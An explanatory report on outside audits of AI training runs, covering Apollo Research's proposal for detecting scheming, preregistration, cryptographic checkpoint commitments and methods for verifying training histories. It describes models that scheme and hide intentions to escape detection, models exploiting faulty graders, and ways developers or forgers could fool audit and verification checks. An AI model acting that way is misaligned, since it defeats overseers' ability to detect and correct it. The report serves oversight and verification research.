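Decisions made in response to results are the hardest of these to count, and they are central to Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 5, 2026). Apollo proposes that outside evaluators examine the whole post-training process as well as the final model. Its main concern is scheming, in which a model pursues misaligned goals while hiding its intentions or capabilities from its developer. Apollo argues that a schemer can escape detection in the final checkpoint if it is careful about when it misbehaves and nobody understands its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do elsewhere. An earlier checkpoint might be worse at avoiding detection. Apollo thinks scheming is likely to be substantially easier to detect during training, but it is very uncertain how much easier.

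It divides the work into three kinds of assessment. The second needs more sensitive access than the first, and the third needs somewhat less than the second.

In *checkpoint evaluations*, the evaluator tests intermediate checkpoints without seeing the training data. The developer can run a fixed set of tests supplied by the evaluator and return the transcripts, or it can give the evaluator direct access to the checkpoints. Apollo prefers direct access because it lets the evaluator follow up on what it finds. The tests should cover tendencies such as power-seeking, or playing along with training to protect a goal, which may surface partway through training and then disappear from view.

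*Data inspections* cover the example datasets used in training, the reinforcement-learning tasks and graders, and the records of the model's attempts at those tasks. A checkpoint evaluation can show that a model schemes in a test, but an inspection could reveal whether training rewarded it for scheming. Apollo suggests starting with old runs, or with the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. The evaluator could also send the developer grading instructions to run and get back only the scores. Bulk data can stay on the developer's machines. A trade secret that fits in one sentence is harder to protect because an evaluator can't unlearn it, so Apollo falls back on confidentiality agreements for such secrets.

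In a *process review*, the developer hands over a log of its interventions. Each entry records a decision, such as branching the run or adding a dataset, and what triggered it, such as an alarming evaluation result.

Apollo's argument for process reviews extends the worry in *Putting up Bumpers* about repeated rewinding and retraining. Each reaction to a warning may be reasonable, but Apollo regards the whole loop as an optimisation process, even if the developer never trains on the warnings directly. For example, a developer might find disturbing passages in the reasoning a model writes before answering, and respond by training the model on examples with nicer reasoning. Apollo argues that if the developer does this often enough, the effect becomes hard to distinguish from training directly against the written reasoning.

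Apollo admits nobody knows yet which kinds of this pressure are acceptable, and calls this the biggest problem with process reviews. It would like a very general measure that developers could report and compare, but expects scientists to agree only after the information starts to become available.

A registration therefore can't yet set a well-founded maximum number of reactions, but it can require the developer to log each one on the day it happens. The developer then can't tidy the entries after seeing the audit, as it could if it handed over the log when training ends. Apollo expects assessments to run alongside training without delaying releases. It argues that outsiders are needed because developers' alignment teams are rushed and nobody else has reason to trust their conclusions. Apollo intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it has a stake in their becoming standard.

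### What existing guidance covers

Several bodies and research groups now ask for plans in advance, but they ask the evaluator for them.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors preregister their questions, metrics and criteria for success, so that they test their conclusions instead of rationalising early findings. They also want auditors to be free to choose their methods and to widen an inquiry when they find something unexpected. Auditors should also check that the system they evaluated matches the one in use, though this check can't reveal candidates that the developer discarded.

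In January 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, published a draft guide called AI 800-2, which it introduces in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft's practices cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results. Comments closed on March 31, and one search in late 2026 found no final version. Nine countries and the European Union support the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), which still linked to the draft in July.

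The International Network's document asks evaluators to specify what they are measuring before they begin. If they refine their prompts or scoring, they should record what they changed each time, why, and how it affected the results. A developer could keep nearly the same log of its training, but the document asks for one only for evaluations. It also excludes evaluations of how a model tends to behave, so it doesn't cover most alignment audits.

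*PREP-Eval v1.0* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) divides an evaluation into six phases. By the end of the third, evaluators have chosen their goals, methods and analysis, and they submit the plan to a time-stamped repository before collecting the full data. They document any changes that result from pilot tests and explain every deviation from the plan in the final report. Early in the process, they also identify the system they will test and justify that choice. The protocol therefore records why evaluators chose a particular model, but not which related models the developer held back.

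The checklist in *Evaluation Cards* covers preregistration, but the platform built on it collects only what evaluators are likely to publish. It leaves pilot runs, mid-run fixes and commitments made before a run to separate preregistration systems, which a card can link to. The platform includes 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and the typical benchmark has only 10.7% of the requested documentation. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party has reported results.

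### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking* (2026), by researchers at Johns Hopkins University and Carnegie Mellon, is about researchers who register their plans after seeing the results. Someone who uses a language model to measure something, such as which of two food diaries contains fewer calories, can privately try prompts on any released model until one gives the desired answer, and then register that prompt as if it were new. To prevent this, the paper proposes that researchers settle their procedure on current models, register it with a rule for which future models qualify, and run it on the first qualifying model to be released.

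To test the idea, the team used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by AI. The team presumed none was, since the reviews predate public chatbots. In the other, the model compared 100 pairs of consecutive food diaries, and the second day had fewer calories in about half of the pairs. The team ran eleven combinations of prompt and settings on fourteen existing models, registered the procedure, and then ran it on six later models. A combination counted as a successful manipulation if it produced a false effect of at least three percentage points.

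Across all twenty models, 17 of 23 successful manipulations in the review task and 32 of 44 in the diary task failed on the next model released (about 73% in both). In the preregistered test, which used the first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, six of seven failed. When the team simulated a researcher who chose combinations strategically, the failure rate fell somewhat but stayed at or above 60%. Testing on the next model did not seem to suppress real effects, which appeared about as often there as in a repeat measurement with the same model.

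With only 100 pairs of diaries, about three combinations in ten would cross the threshold by chance. If each model's result were pure chance, about seven in ten of those combinations would fail on the next model, which is close to the team's 73%. This shows that the protocol filters out lucky results, but it is weaker evidence of how the protocol handles a prompt that reliably biases every model.

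The preregistered test also provides a useful example of a deviation. Its seven manipulations were those that had worked on GPT-5.4, which came out shortly before the registration and was missing from the registered list of earlier models. The team discloses this and published the full grid of results, so a reader can redo the comparison with the previous model, GPT-5.3 Chat. All five manipulations that had worked on that model failed on Grok 4.20, so the deviation did not make the result look better.

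The protocol prevents backdating because another company controls the model's release date, and that date is public. If the registration is older than the model, an outside researcher can't have searched for a prompt that works on it. Waiting for a newer model is not enough by itself, since four of the six later models still had at least one combination that produced a false effect. The median wait is only about ten days.

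Auditors could preregister their methods and pass criteria before they receive a developer's next candidate. Preregistration works less well for the developer, because it may be the only party that knows when its training began. It could train ten models, keep one, and then register a plan for a single run. To rule this out, someone outside the company needs evidence that the run started after the registration. One option is to take the run's random seeds from a public draw held after the filing date, but an auditor would still have to confirm that the run used them.

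A developer could also file ten plans and later cite the one that worked out. The researchers acknowledge that their own protocol has this problem, and note that one registry blocks near-duplicate entries while another makes every entry public after an embargo. Each registration should at least list every other one the developer has filed for the same model.

### If training is too improvised to plan

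People who have worked on frontier models may find this unrealistic. Apollo writes that many things go wrong unexpectedly during post-training, and a plan may be obsolete a month after it is written. How serious this problem is depends on the kind of plan. Suppose that halfway through a run, the model starts exploiting a faulty grader, so its reward climbs while its answers get worse.

Under a fixed plan, the developer can either keep using the faulty grader or break the plan. Breaking it would be sensible, and readers would see the deviation. But if nearly every developer breaks its plan within weeks, readers will learn to ignore deviations, including the ones that matter.

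A conditional plan sets out beforehand how the developer will respond to a given result. The developer might register that if reward rises for 500 steps while human ratings of a sample of answers fall, it will return to the last checkpoint before the two diverged, repair the grader and restart, at most three times. Vaccaro accepts staged designs if researchers write the decision rules in advance, and gives the example of lengthening the context by 500 tokens if accuracy in a pilot falls below 20%. Readers can then see how often the developer used each rule and that it chose the response before it knew the result. They learn very little from a rule such as "adjust the data if undesirable behaviour appears", because it permits almost anything.

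The developer can file a dated amendment for events that nobody foresaw. Apollo's pairing of a decision with its trigger is a good basis for the amendment. The developer should also state which audit results it had already seen and how the change affects the list of candidates. Readers can then tell whether the developer dropped the third run before or after that run failed its audit, but not whether it would have made the same change if the audit had gone well.

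In *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, Lu, Zhu and Li (2026) study how scoring choices can reorder language-processing models whose predictions stay the same. They published 147 timestamped amendments to their plan, each with a one-line summary. They kept failed predictions on record and labelled analyses they chose after freezing the plan. For instance, they report that their new method performs about as well as the best single scoring rule, but disclose that they picked the margin for "about as well" after the freeze, so readers can discount the claim accordingly. Few readers will go through 147 amendments, so a developer with a similar number should mark the ones that affected candidates or audits.

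The three kinds of plan suit different fields. Most of the improvisation in training concerns data and settings, where conditional rules and amendments make sense. The number of audits, who sees the results, how repeated audits combine and when to stop are arrangements with the auditor, and a faulty grader gives no reason to change them. A developer that has no idea how many datasets it will need to fix can still promise to submit three candidates and then stop. These fields should be fixed, and a developer that changes one after seeing a result should expect readers to be suspicious. (Whether this much detail improves compliance is a question on which clinical trials offer some evidence.)

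Developers could also delay the strict part of the plan. Vaccaro encourages pilot work as long as the registration makes clear where it ends and the confirmatory test begins. A developer could experiment freely until it settled on a recipe, disclose how many models it had tested by then and how many had failed, and register only the final runs in detail. This would be much less demanding for the people doing the training, but readers would depend on the developer's own count of failures from before the detailed register began.

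## Commit to the checkpoints

A registration can name "the checkpoint at step 20,000 of run 3" as a candidate, but the developer could still give the auditor a different file with that label. The developer can rule this out by publishing a cryptographic commitment to each candidate before the audit. The cryptography is old and takes little compute. Deciding what the commitment should cover and when to publish it is harder. For some audits, a signed list in the auditor's files will do just as well.

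### Hashes and random values

A hash function computes a fixed-length value, called a hash, from a file of any size. SHA-256, the usual choice, gives 256 bits, normally written as 64 characters. The same file always has the same hash, and even a tiny edit produces a hash that looks unrelated. The documentation for falsify, a small program for locking evaluation criteria, has an example file that requires a model to reach an accuracy of 0.85. The file's hash begins 9cb2a71b, but if someone lowers the requirement to 0.80, the hash begins 77559d46.

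Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash, though such files must exist because there are more possible files than hashes. Trying files at random would take around 2^128 attempts, or about ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts a second. So a developer that has published a checkpoint's hash can't swap the checkpoint later.

A bare hash may give away more than the developer wants, because anyone can hash a guess and see whether it matches. If the file contains only the number of planned runs, an outsider can hash "1", "2", "3" and so on, and learn the number in well under a second. Guessing the weights of a large model is hopeless, but someone with a leaked copy could confirm that it was one of the candidates. To prevent this, the developer draws a long random value and hashes it together with the file:

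commitment = H(r ‖ file)

Here H is the hash function, r is the random value, and ‖ means "followed by". To open the commitment, the developer hands over r and the file, and the recipient recomputes the hash. (The random value needs a fixed length, or the developer could later dispute where it ends and the file begins.)

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) explains that a cryptographic commitment should be *hiding*, meaning that it reveals nothing about the file, and *binding*, meaning that nobody can feasibly open it to two different files. In the formula above, the random value makes the commitment hiding, and the difficulty of finding two inputs with the same hash makes it binding. An audit depends mainly on binding, so a developer that doesn't mind outsiders confirming their guesses about the file can leave out the random value.

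### A checkpoint in four shards

The developer first has to decide exactly which bytes to hash. The same weights will have a different hash if they are stored in a different file format, in a different order or with different labels. If the developer re-saves a checkpoint with newer software before the audit, an honest copy may fail the check. *What writing the same spec in four languages taught me about YAML* describes this kind of trouble with PRML, the format that falsify uses, even though the files were only a few lines long. Rewriting the software in JavaScript, Go and Rust exposed a different bug in the specification each time. For weights, the simplest solution is to hash the files exactly as the training software saved them and leave them unchanged until the audit is over.

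Developers usually split a large checkpoint into several files, or shards. Suppose a checkpoint takes up one terabyte, in four shards of 250 gigabytes. At one gigabyte a second, one processor would need about 17 minutes to hash it, and four working in parallel would need about four. The developer can then combine the results in a *Merkle tree*, where each value above the bottom row is the hash of the two values below it. The layout here follows Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, with a random value added to each shard for hiding:

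- a = H(0 ‖ r₁ ‖ shard 1)
- b = H(0 ‖ r₂ ‖ shard 2)
- c = H(0 ‖ r₃ ‖ shard 3)
- d = H(0 ‖ r₄ ‖ shard 4)
- e = H(1 ‖ a ‖ b)
- f = H(1 ‖ c ‖ d)
- root = H(1 ‖ e ‖ f)

The developer publishes only the root. Later it gives the auditor the four shards and their random values, and the auditor recomputes all seven hashes and compares the last one with the published root. If a single bit of shard 3 has changed, c will be different, and so will f and the root.

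The auditor can also check shard 3 without seeing the others. The developer supplies the shard, r₃, d and e. The auditor computes c from the shard and r₃, then f from c and d, then the root from e and f. The values d and e reveal nothing about the other shards. For a checkpoint with 1,000 shards, the auditor would need at most ten such values instead of two.

Without the 0 or 1 at the start of each input, the developer could claim that the checkpoint had only two tiny shards, one consisting of a followed by b and the other of c followed by d. These would produce the same e, f and root as the real shards.

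A safety audit needs the whole model, so the tree mostly helps to locate a faulty file. A developer can also put many candidates under one root and reveal only some of them, but that matters more when someone is looking for omitted runs. For an audit, a plain list of hashes is often enough. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, has a format that lists every file in a model bundle with its hash and covers the whole list with one digital signature. Only the holder of the private key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announces a tool that signs or verifies a model with a single command. The developer would still have to keep the list private or add random values before hashing if it wanted the commitment to hide the model.

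Whoever computes the hash for the audit must hash the copy that the auditor examines. Many developers will want to keep their weights on their own machines. If the auditor works on those machines and relies on a hash that the developer's software displays, the software could display the right value while running another model. The auditor should bring its own hashing program and check which files the model server loads.

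### What to bind besides the weights

Users of a product never interact with the weights alone. The developer adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before each conversation, and usually safety filters, which block some requests and answers. The product also includes sampling settings, tools and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces the network reads. The developer can alter any of these without changing the committed weights. If an audit found that a model behaved well under a strict system prompt, and the developer then shortened the prompt, the weights would still match the commitment.

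The developer should therefore commit to the whole bundle, adding the prompt, filters and settings to the tree as files. If it sells the model in several forms, it can commit to several bundles. An auditor who examined only the weights can then identify exactly which part of the bundle the findings cover.

Developers often train a model with 16 bits per weight and serve a copy rounded to eight or four, which is cheaper to run. If the developer saves the rounded copy as a new file, its hash won't match the original commitment, so the auditor will at least notice the change. But if the serving software rounds the weights as it loads them, the file on disk still matches the commitment while users get answers from a slightly different model. The developer should therefore record the precision and the rounding procedure, and the auditor should preferably examine the rounded model if that is what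 users will get.

Even with a complete bundle, users can't check which model answered them. In an Internet-Draft, a proposal for an internet standard, Sharif lists fine-tuning, quantization (the rounding just described), deployment and serving among the stages where someone can tamper with a model or replace it. Signing the stored files doesn't cover the model's outputs, and Sharif writes that no production system signs individual outputs in a way that ties them to a model version.

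A developer could make silent substitutions riskier by including the commitment in the model's version name. An auditor could then send the same prompts to the public product and to the committed bundle and compare the answers, if the developer serves the model with settings that make answers repeatable. A stronger method is for the provider to attach a *zero-knowledge proof* to each answer. According to Luck and colleagues, a customer can use the proof to verify that the committed model produced the answer, without the model being revealed. Computing a proof for every answer from a very large model would take a lot of computation, so spot checks seem more realistic.

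### Dating a commitment

A developer could write any date it likes on a commitment, so an outsider has to supply the date. The standard way is to use a service called a timestamp authority. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), widely known as RFC 3161, defines the protocol. The developer sends the authority a hash of the file, and the authority adds the time, signs the two together and returns the result without seeing the file itself. Under the protocol, the authority must not name the customer in the timestamp, so the developer has to sign the commitment first to show readers whose it is.

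A timestamp proves that a file existed by a certain time, but not how long it had existed before then. A developer could train a model in January, commit to it in March and claim it was trained in March, and the timestamp would still be genuine.

Two timestamps can show which of two events came first if they are far enough apart. Suppose the authority's clock is accurate to within one second, and the authority stamps a developer's commitment at 10:00:00 and an auditor's choice of tests 1.5 seconds later. Under the protocol, the order is uncertain because the gap is smaller than the two margins of error combined. An authority can promise to order all its own timestamps correctly, but that promise doesn't cover timestamps from other authorities. Leaving a day between the two events avoids the problem.

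The developer keeps the timestamp and can discard it if the commitment becomes embarrassing. A *transparency log* makes that harder because it is a public list whose operator can add entries but can't remove any unnoticed. The best-known logs record the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, but Laurie and colleagues note that the mechanism would work for any kind of data.

A log is itself a Merkle tree, whose bottom row grows as entries arrive. When the operator accepts an entry, it returns a signed timestamp. It can later supply an inclusion proof, which works like the check of shard 3 above. To show that nobody has altered older entries, the operator supplies a *consistency proof*. Suppose a reader noted the root when the log had four entries, and the log now has seven. The new root is the hash of the old root and a value covering entries five to seven. The operator sends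 that value, and the reader hashes it with the old root and compares the result with the new root. If the operator had changed or deleted any of the first four entries, the two would not match.

If the developer's commitment is entry 4 and the auditor's list of tests is entry 7, the reader knows which came first without trusting anyone's clock. But a dishonest operator could show the auditor and the public different versions of the log, each internally consistent. Laurie and colleagues therefore advise treating a log as a trusted third party, and their specification doesn't cover how to catch such an operator. Readers would notice the discrepancy if they compared the roots they had received, so it helps if several organisations keep copies.

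### Commit before the tests are known

Even a flawless commitment with a trustworthy date can be nearly useless if the developer makes it too late. Luck and colleagues studied schemes in which a provider commits to a private model and then proves to an auditor, again with zero-knowledge proofs, that the model is accurate or fair on a set of audit data. The proofs are sound, but they cover only that set. People who rely on them want to know how the model will behave on new data, and the proofs are good evidence of that only if the provider didn't know the audit data when it committed to the model.

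If the provider knew even some of the test data, it could prepare a model that does well on the test and badly elsewhere. In one demonstration, a model certified as more than 99% accurate got less than 30% right on fresh data of the same kind. The commitment worked as intended, because the certified model was the deployed one. Luck and colleagues examined nine earlier schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable, several because their designers expected tests to use public datasets.

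The remedy is a fixed order of events, which they call "commit-sample-prove". The provider commits to its model, the auditor then draws fresh test data, and only after that does the provider prove how the model performs on it. For accuracy, they also work out how much the auditor can conclude. Let t be the highest acceptable error rate, and δ a margin. The auditor passes a model whose measured error on n fresh examples is at most t + δ. The chance of passing a model whose true error exceeds t + 2δ is then no more than:

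2e^(−2nδ²)

The same limit applies to the chance of failing a model whose true error is t or less. With 10,000 examples and a margin of two percentage points, the limit is about 0.07%. If t is 5%, the auditor passes models that measure up to 7% and can be confident that their true error is no more than 9%. With only 100 examples, the margin would need to be almost 20 points for the same confidence, though this formula overstates the margin needed when errors are rare.

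These figures don't apply to a search for hidden objectives, because auditors rarely draw thousands of random examples for one, and a model may misbehave only in situations that nobody thought to sample. The order of events still matters, because a developer that knows which 200 scenarios an auditor will use can end up fitting its model to them without dishonest intent, just by fixing the problems that similar scenarios reveal. The auditor's general methods are harder to keep secret, since researchers publish them, but the auditor can keep its particular prompts, scenarios and probes private until the developer has committed to its checkpoints.

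For a registration with several candidates, the order would be:

1. The developer finishes the registered runs and commits to every candidate, along with its prompt, filters and settings.
2. The developer signs the commitments and gets an outside service to date them.
3. The auditor checks their number and date against the registration, and only then draws the tests.
4. The developer opens the commitments, and the auditor recomputes the hashes from the files.
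5. The auditor tests all the candidates and reports the results together.

Good tests can take weeks to write, so an auditor may not want to wait until the developer has committed to start. The auditor can instead write the tests beforehand, publish a commitment to the test file, and reveal the file once the developer's commitments are in. This also prevents the auditor from softening the tests after seeing the model. But the tests could leak before the developer commits, which can't happen if they are written afterwards. If the auditor prepares a large pool of scenarios and draws from it at random after the developer commits, a leak of a few scenarios does less damage.

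Luck and colleagues conclude that audits are unlikely to be secure if they use public test data, or reuse data that an earlier audit has largely revealed to the provider. If the auditor explains in detail why a candidate failed, its replacement therefore needs new tests as well as a new commitment. Rewinding and retraining takes more work than it seems to, because each detailed report uses up some of the auditor's tests.

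### PRML, a working example

PRML (Pre-Registered ML Manifest) provides most of this machinery for evaluation criteria. A PRML file has nine fields, including the measure, the threshold, the random seed and a hash of the test dataset. The falsify tool puts the file into a standard form and computes its SHA-256 hash. The user can then get an RFC 3161 timestamp and an entry in Rekor, a public transparency log. With the sealed option, the user publishes only the hash and timestamps and keeps the file private.

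After the evaluation, the user enters the observed result. In the example, the required accuracy is 0.85, so the program prints PASS for a result of 0.934 and would print FAIL for a result below 0.85. If someone has lowered the threshold to 0.80 in the meantime, the program prints TAMPERED, even though 0.934 is above both thresholds.

The author claims only that a PRML receipt proves that the criteria existed by a given time and have not changed since. According to the falsify documentation, a receipt can't show that the evaluation took place after the timestamp, that the reported result is true, or that the threshold was sensible. The program accepts whatever result the user types in. PRML also leaves the choice of model open, as any evaluation preregistration does.

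In October 2026 the project used its own method to test SynthID-Text, an open-source watermark for AI-generated text. It fixed six pass criteria before the main run, then reported that eight of twelve outcomes met them and four did not. The record looks honest, but it is a single case from the people who built the tool, so it is only weak evidence of what the format would do for a developer under commercial pressure.

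PRML is a very small project, and nearly everything known about it comes from its author. In a funding request, *Independent cryptographic review of PRML*, the author asks for $6,000 to pay an outsider to try to break it. According to the request, one person wrote the specification and all four versions of the software, so the versions' agreement proves less than it might seem to. The author had received no outside money by then, and worries that PRML may still have no other users even if the review goes well. PRML also lacks a standard way to tie the locked criteria to evidence from the evaluation itself, and developing one is part of a larger request for up to $25,000.

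The author has also set a deadline for the project. Development will stop, apart from maintenance, unless someone has made a PRML receipt a condition for accepting an evaluation, or paid for work that uses one, by February 1, 2027. The original deadline was December 1, 2026, with a narrower criterion. In a good example of a disclosed deviation, the author changed both and later published a correction because the public page was out of date.

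There does seem to be a need for something like PRML. The author read 29 case studies from a Singapore government programme that asks participants to publish the thresholds they use to interpret results, and could work out the rule separating a good result from a bad one in only three. But one assurance firm objected that its assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing begins, which the author calls the strongest objection so far. If the client and the assessor have both signed such a plan, they may have little use for a public hash of it.

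### When a signed file is enough

The firm's objection applies to checkpoints too. The developer can send the auditor a signed list with the hash of every candidate, and the auditor can confirm receipt and file the list before drawing any tests. The auditor can then check each model against the list, and knows the order of events because it took part in them. This doesn't require a Merkle tree, and the random values add little if the auditor has already signed a confidentiality agreement. If the auditor can store the checkpoints themselves, the hashes only make it quicker to compare copies.

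Readers of the report then have to trust the auditor about the list and its date. They usually have to trust the auditor anyway, because an auditor willing to backdate a list for a client could more easily write a false report. When one independent auditor examines a few candidates over a few weeks, cryptographic receipts would add little to the signed list.

An outside timestamp is more useful when the people holding the record have an obvious interest in what it shows. If the developer's own staff carry out the audit, a signed file on the company's servers won't persuade a sceptic, because the company controls both the file and the clock. An auditor that depends on one developer for most of its income has the same problem to a lesser degree. Timestamps also help when several auditors share the work and none of them saw the whole sequence, or when a dispute arises years later and the people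 who exchanged the list have left. In these cases the developer can keep the plain signed list and have an outside authority timestamp its hash, which takes one short message and doesn't require publishing the list.

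## Check that a checkpoint came from the declared run

A commitment fixes a checkpoint's weights but doesn't show how they were trained. In the sample registration, the developer promised four candidates, each from step 20,000 of a run with declared data, settings and seed. Suppose it trained run 3 as declared, disliked an early test result, and trained the model for another 200 steps on examples that resemble the auditor's usual scenarios. It could commit to the altered checkpoint as "run 3, step 20,000", and the hash would match at the audit.

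To rule this out, an auditor has to check how the developer produced the weights. Researchers have been developing ways to do this since 2021, and the largest tests now involve models with a few billion parameters. None of the tests described here covers reinforcement learning, which is a serious gap because the post-training that produces the candidates usually includes it. Even a perfect check of run 3 would give the auditor no information about runs that the developer left out of the register.

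### Re-running a sample of the run

The developer first has to keep a *training transcript*, which consists of the data in the order the run used it, the settings, and checkpoints from along the way. With the transcript, a verifier could repeat the whole run and see where it ends, but that costs as much as the original training. Most of the practical methods therefore re-run only a sample:

1. The developer divides the run into segments and saves a checkpoint at each boundary. A run of 20,000 steps might have 1,000 segments of 20 steps. Each checkpoint has to include the optimizer state, the running averages that many training methods use to calculate the next adjustment.
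2. The developer commits to all the checkpoints and the data order under one Merkle root.
3. The verifier then draws some segments at random.
4. For each one, the developer hands over the starting checkpoint, the data and the final checkpoint. The verifier checks them against the root, runs the 20 steps and compares the result with the developer's.

As with an auditor's tests, the random numbers must be drawn after the developer commits. If readers trust the auditor, the auditor can draw them in private. *OVIG* and *SciCheck* instead take them from public randomness that doesn't exist until the developer has committed, such as the hash of the next entry on a blockchain.

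Each segment must also start exactly where the previous one ended, the first must start from the declared file, and the last must end at the checkpoint that the auditor examines. *OVIG* requires all of this. The procedure in *SciCheck* doesn't yet, so someone could commit to segments from one run and submit the model from another, as the paper acknowledges.

If a fraction f of the segments is false and the verifier checks k of them, the chance of drawing at least one false segment is:

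1 − (1 − f)^k

With 5% of the segments false, 50 checks catch the fraud about 92% of the time. With 1% false, they catch it only about 40% of the time, and the verifier would need 299 checks to reach 95%. (The formula assumes a very long run. If a run has only 1,000 segments and the verifier never draws the same one twice, about 260 checks are enough, but that is still a quarter of the training.)

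Random checks are therefore good at exposing a largely invented history but can easily miss a brief intervention. If the developer put all of its 200 extra steps in one segment, randomly checking 50 of the 1,000 segments would find them 5% of the time. A verifier can improve on this by measuring how far the weights moved in each segment and re-running the segments with suspiciously large changes.

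### Proof-of-learning and its successor

Proof-of-learning, the first of these methods, was meant to settle who owns a model. It was designed to stop someone from claiming credit for a model without paying to train one, so it only has to make a false transcript more expensive than honest training. Attackers later defeated it by choosing a convenient starting point or by constructing data that pushed the weights towards a chosen target. A developer hiding something from a safety auditor is harder to stop, because they may be willing to spend more than honest training would have cost.

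In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) set a stricter goal called Proof-of-Training-Data, under which no feasible amount of computation should let a developer pass off a false dataset as the one it used. They don't claim to have achieved this, and describe their methods as heuristics and an opening proposal.

One of these methods takes away the developer's control over the seed. The developer hashes every training example, combines the hashes with a number it chooses, and hashes the combination to get the seed, which determines both the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing a single bit of one example completely changes the order. This prevents a forger from tailoring an example to a particular moment in training, because the forger doesn't know what the weights will be when that example comes up.

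Choi and colleagues let the developer choose the extra number so that it can run several experiments on the same data. For a register this is a loophole, because the number has 32 bits and so offers about four billion seeds to choose from. Taking the number from a public draw, as suggested earlier for seeds, would close it if the developer had already registered the hash of its dataset. Re-run segments that confirm the data order would then also show that the run started after the draw. (Post-training starts from existing weights, so there the seed would fix the data order but not the starting point.)

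The other method relies on models briefly overfitting to whatever they have just seen. For a training example d and a checkpoint W, Choi and colleagues define memorisation as:

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

Loss measures how badly the model predicts the text, so M is high when the model does better on d than on similar text it hasn't seen. M peaks at the first checkpoint after the model trains on d, then fades. A verifier can take 1% of the data from each segment and check whether M peaks where the transcript implies it should. This only requires running the model, which takes much less compute than training it. In the main experiments, on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, the new tests used about 1.3% as much compute as the original training. The effect also appeared in public models with up to a billion parameters, and was clearer in the larger ones.

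The memorisation test exposes a transcript that begins with one run and switches to another, because the later checkpoints have no trace of the earlier data. It also exposes forged intermediate checkpoints made by averaging two real ones. It can't detect extra data, since a verifier can test only the examples it knows about. Choi and colleagues simulated this by adding 50% more text of the same kind, or 5% of computer code, to one segment. The memorisation test showed nothing unusual, but the weights moved noticeably further than in other segments, and re-running the segment confirmed the discrepancy. They concede that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments would escape all their checks, and that they can't yet detect backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers), both of which would worry a safety auditor.

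### Why honest re-runs disagree

Re-running a segment is complicated by rounding, which usually makes the same training steps give different weights on different hardware. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two answers when it adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds them from left to right, it rounds back to 1.00 after each step. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used for training, split long sums among thousands of parallel threads, and different GPU models split them differently. Each discrepancy is tiny, but every training step builds on the results of the last, so the differences in the weights grow.

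A verifier can allow for the drift by setting a tolerance. *SciCheck* defines the error of a re-run segment as the distance between the verifier's final weights and the developer's, divided by the distance the weights moved during the re-run. A forger who reuses one old checkpoint for every skipped segment gets an error of 1, because the forger's submitted weights never change. To set the tolerance, the verifier re-runs segments of its own honest training and multiplies the largest error by ten, with a small minimum.

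The researchers tested this on three kinds of small network with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, drawing ten segments per run. When 10% of a run was invented, 31% to 47% of the forgeries passed, depending on the network; the formula predicts 35%. When 30% was invented, 2% to 4% passed, and when half was invented, none did. The verifier also caught every run in which data labels were corrupted or updates were tampered with from start to finish, since any segment it drew would be false. It wrongly rejected 4.4% of honest runs for one network and none for the other two.

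For that third network, an image classifier, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. At the upper end, a segment could finish far from where honest training would have taken it and still pass. In one case, a forger stopped training 35 steps into a 50-step segment, and the run passed even though the verifier sampled that segment.

*SciCheck*'s second layer compares statistics from every training step with those of a reference run that the verifier trains itself. The developer reports its own statistics, so a forger can copy genuine ones, and the detectors did little better than chance at telling such forgeries from honest runs. In these tests, the random re-runs worked at least as well without this layer. Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as one full retraining, mostly because of the reference run. Re-running the ten segments took under 1.5 seconds.

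The researchers also propose a way to save storage, which matters for large models because 1,000 checkpoints of a terabyte each take up a petabyte. After each epoch, or pass through the data, the developer commits to its checkpoints, the verifier draws segments from that epoch, and the developer deletes the rest. This cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17. But a developer that knows there will be only ten draws can safely fake the rest of the run after the tenth. Deciding separately for each segment whether to check it would fix this, because the developer could not use past draws to predict later ones. So far this part exists only as a design. In the experiments, the researchers drew the segments at the start and did not use a ledger.

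### Comparing gradients

If checkers only limit the distance between weights, an attacker can stay within the limit by making small changes in a well-chosen direction. *OVIG*, designed for companies that pay a provider to fine-tune a model, therefore compares gradients, which specify how a batch of data would adjust each weight. The checkers re-run a stretch of training, then compute the gradient for the same batch twice, once with their own final weights and once with the provider's. They accept the stretch if the differences between the two gradients stay within limits set from honest re-runs on ten types of GPU.

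The researchers tested this against an attacker who knows the limits and pushes the model as far as they allow. The attacker tried to change 100 selected answers from Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model, while about 25 million of its parameters were being trained. The attack changed 86 answers with no checks and none within *OVIG*'s limits. With a tolerance on weights instead, checked over stretches of 2,000 steps, all 100 attacks succeeded. A version of the memorisation test let through 86. *OVIG*'s designers built both rival checks themselves, in simplified form, but the comparison suggests that a loose tolerance on weights is unsafe over long stretches.

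The results apply only to stretches of training that someone checks. In the recommended setup, checkers re-run 5% of the training, which adds 14.3% to the total computation. A single false stretch therefore has a 5% chance of being checked. *OVIG* compensates for this low chance by requiring a deposit, which the provider loses if a check fails.

This works if cheating is worth little, but a clean safety audit could be very valuable. According to *OVIG*'s formula, if undetected cheating were worth $100 million and the chance of detection were 5%, the deposit would have to exceed about $2 billion. The scheme also depends on a committee with an honest majority and does not keep the training data private.

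### Making re-runs match exactly

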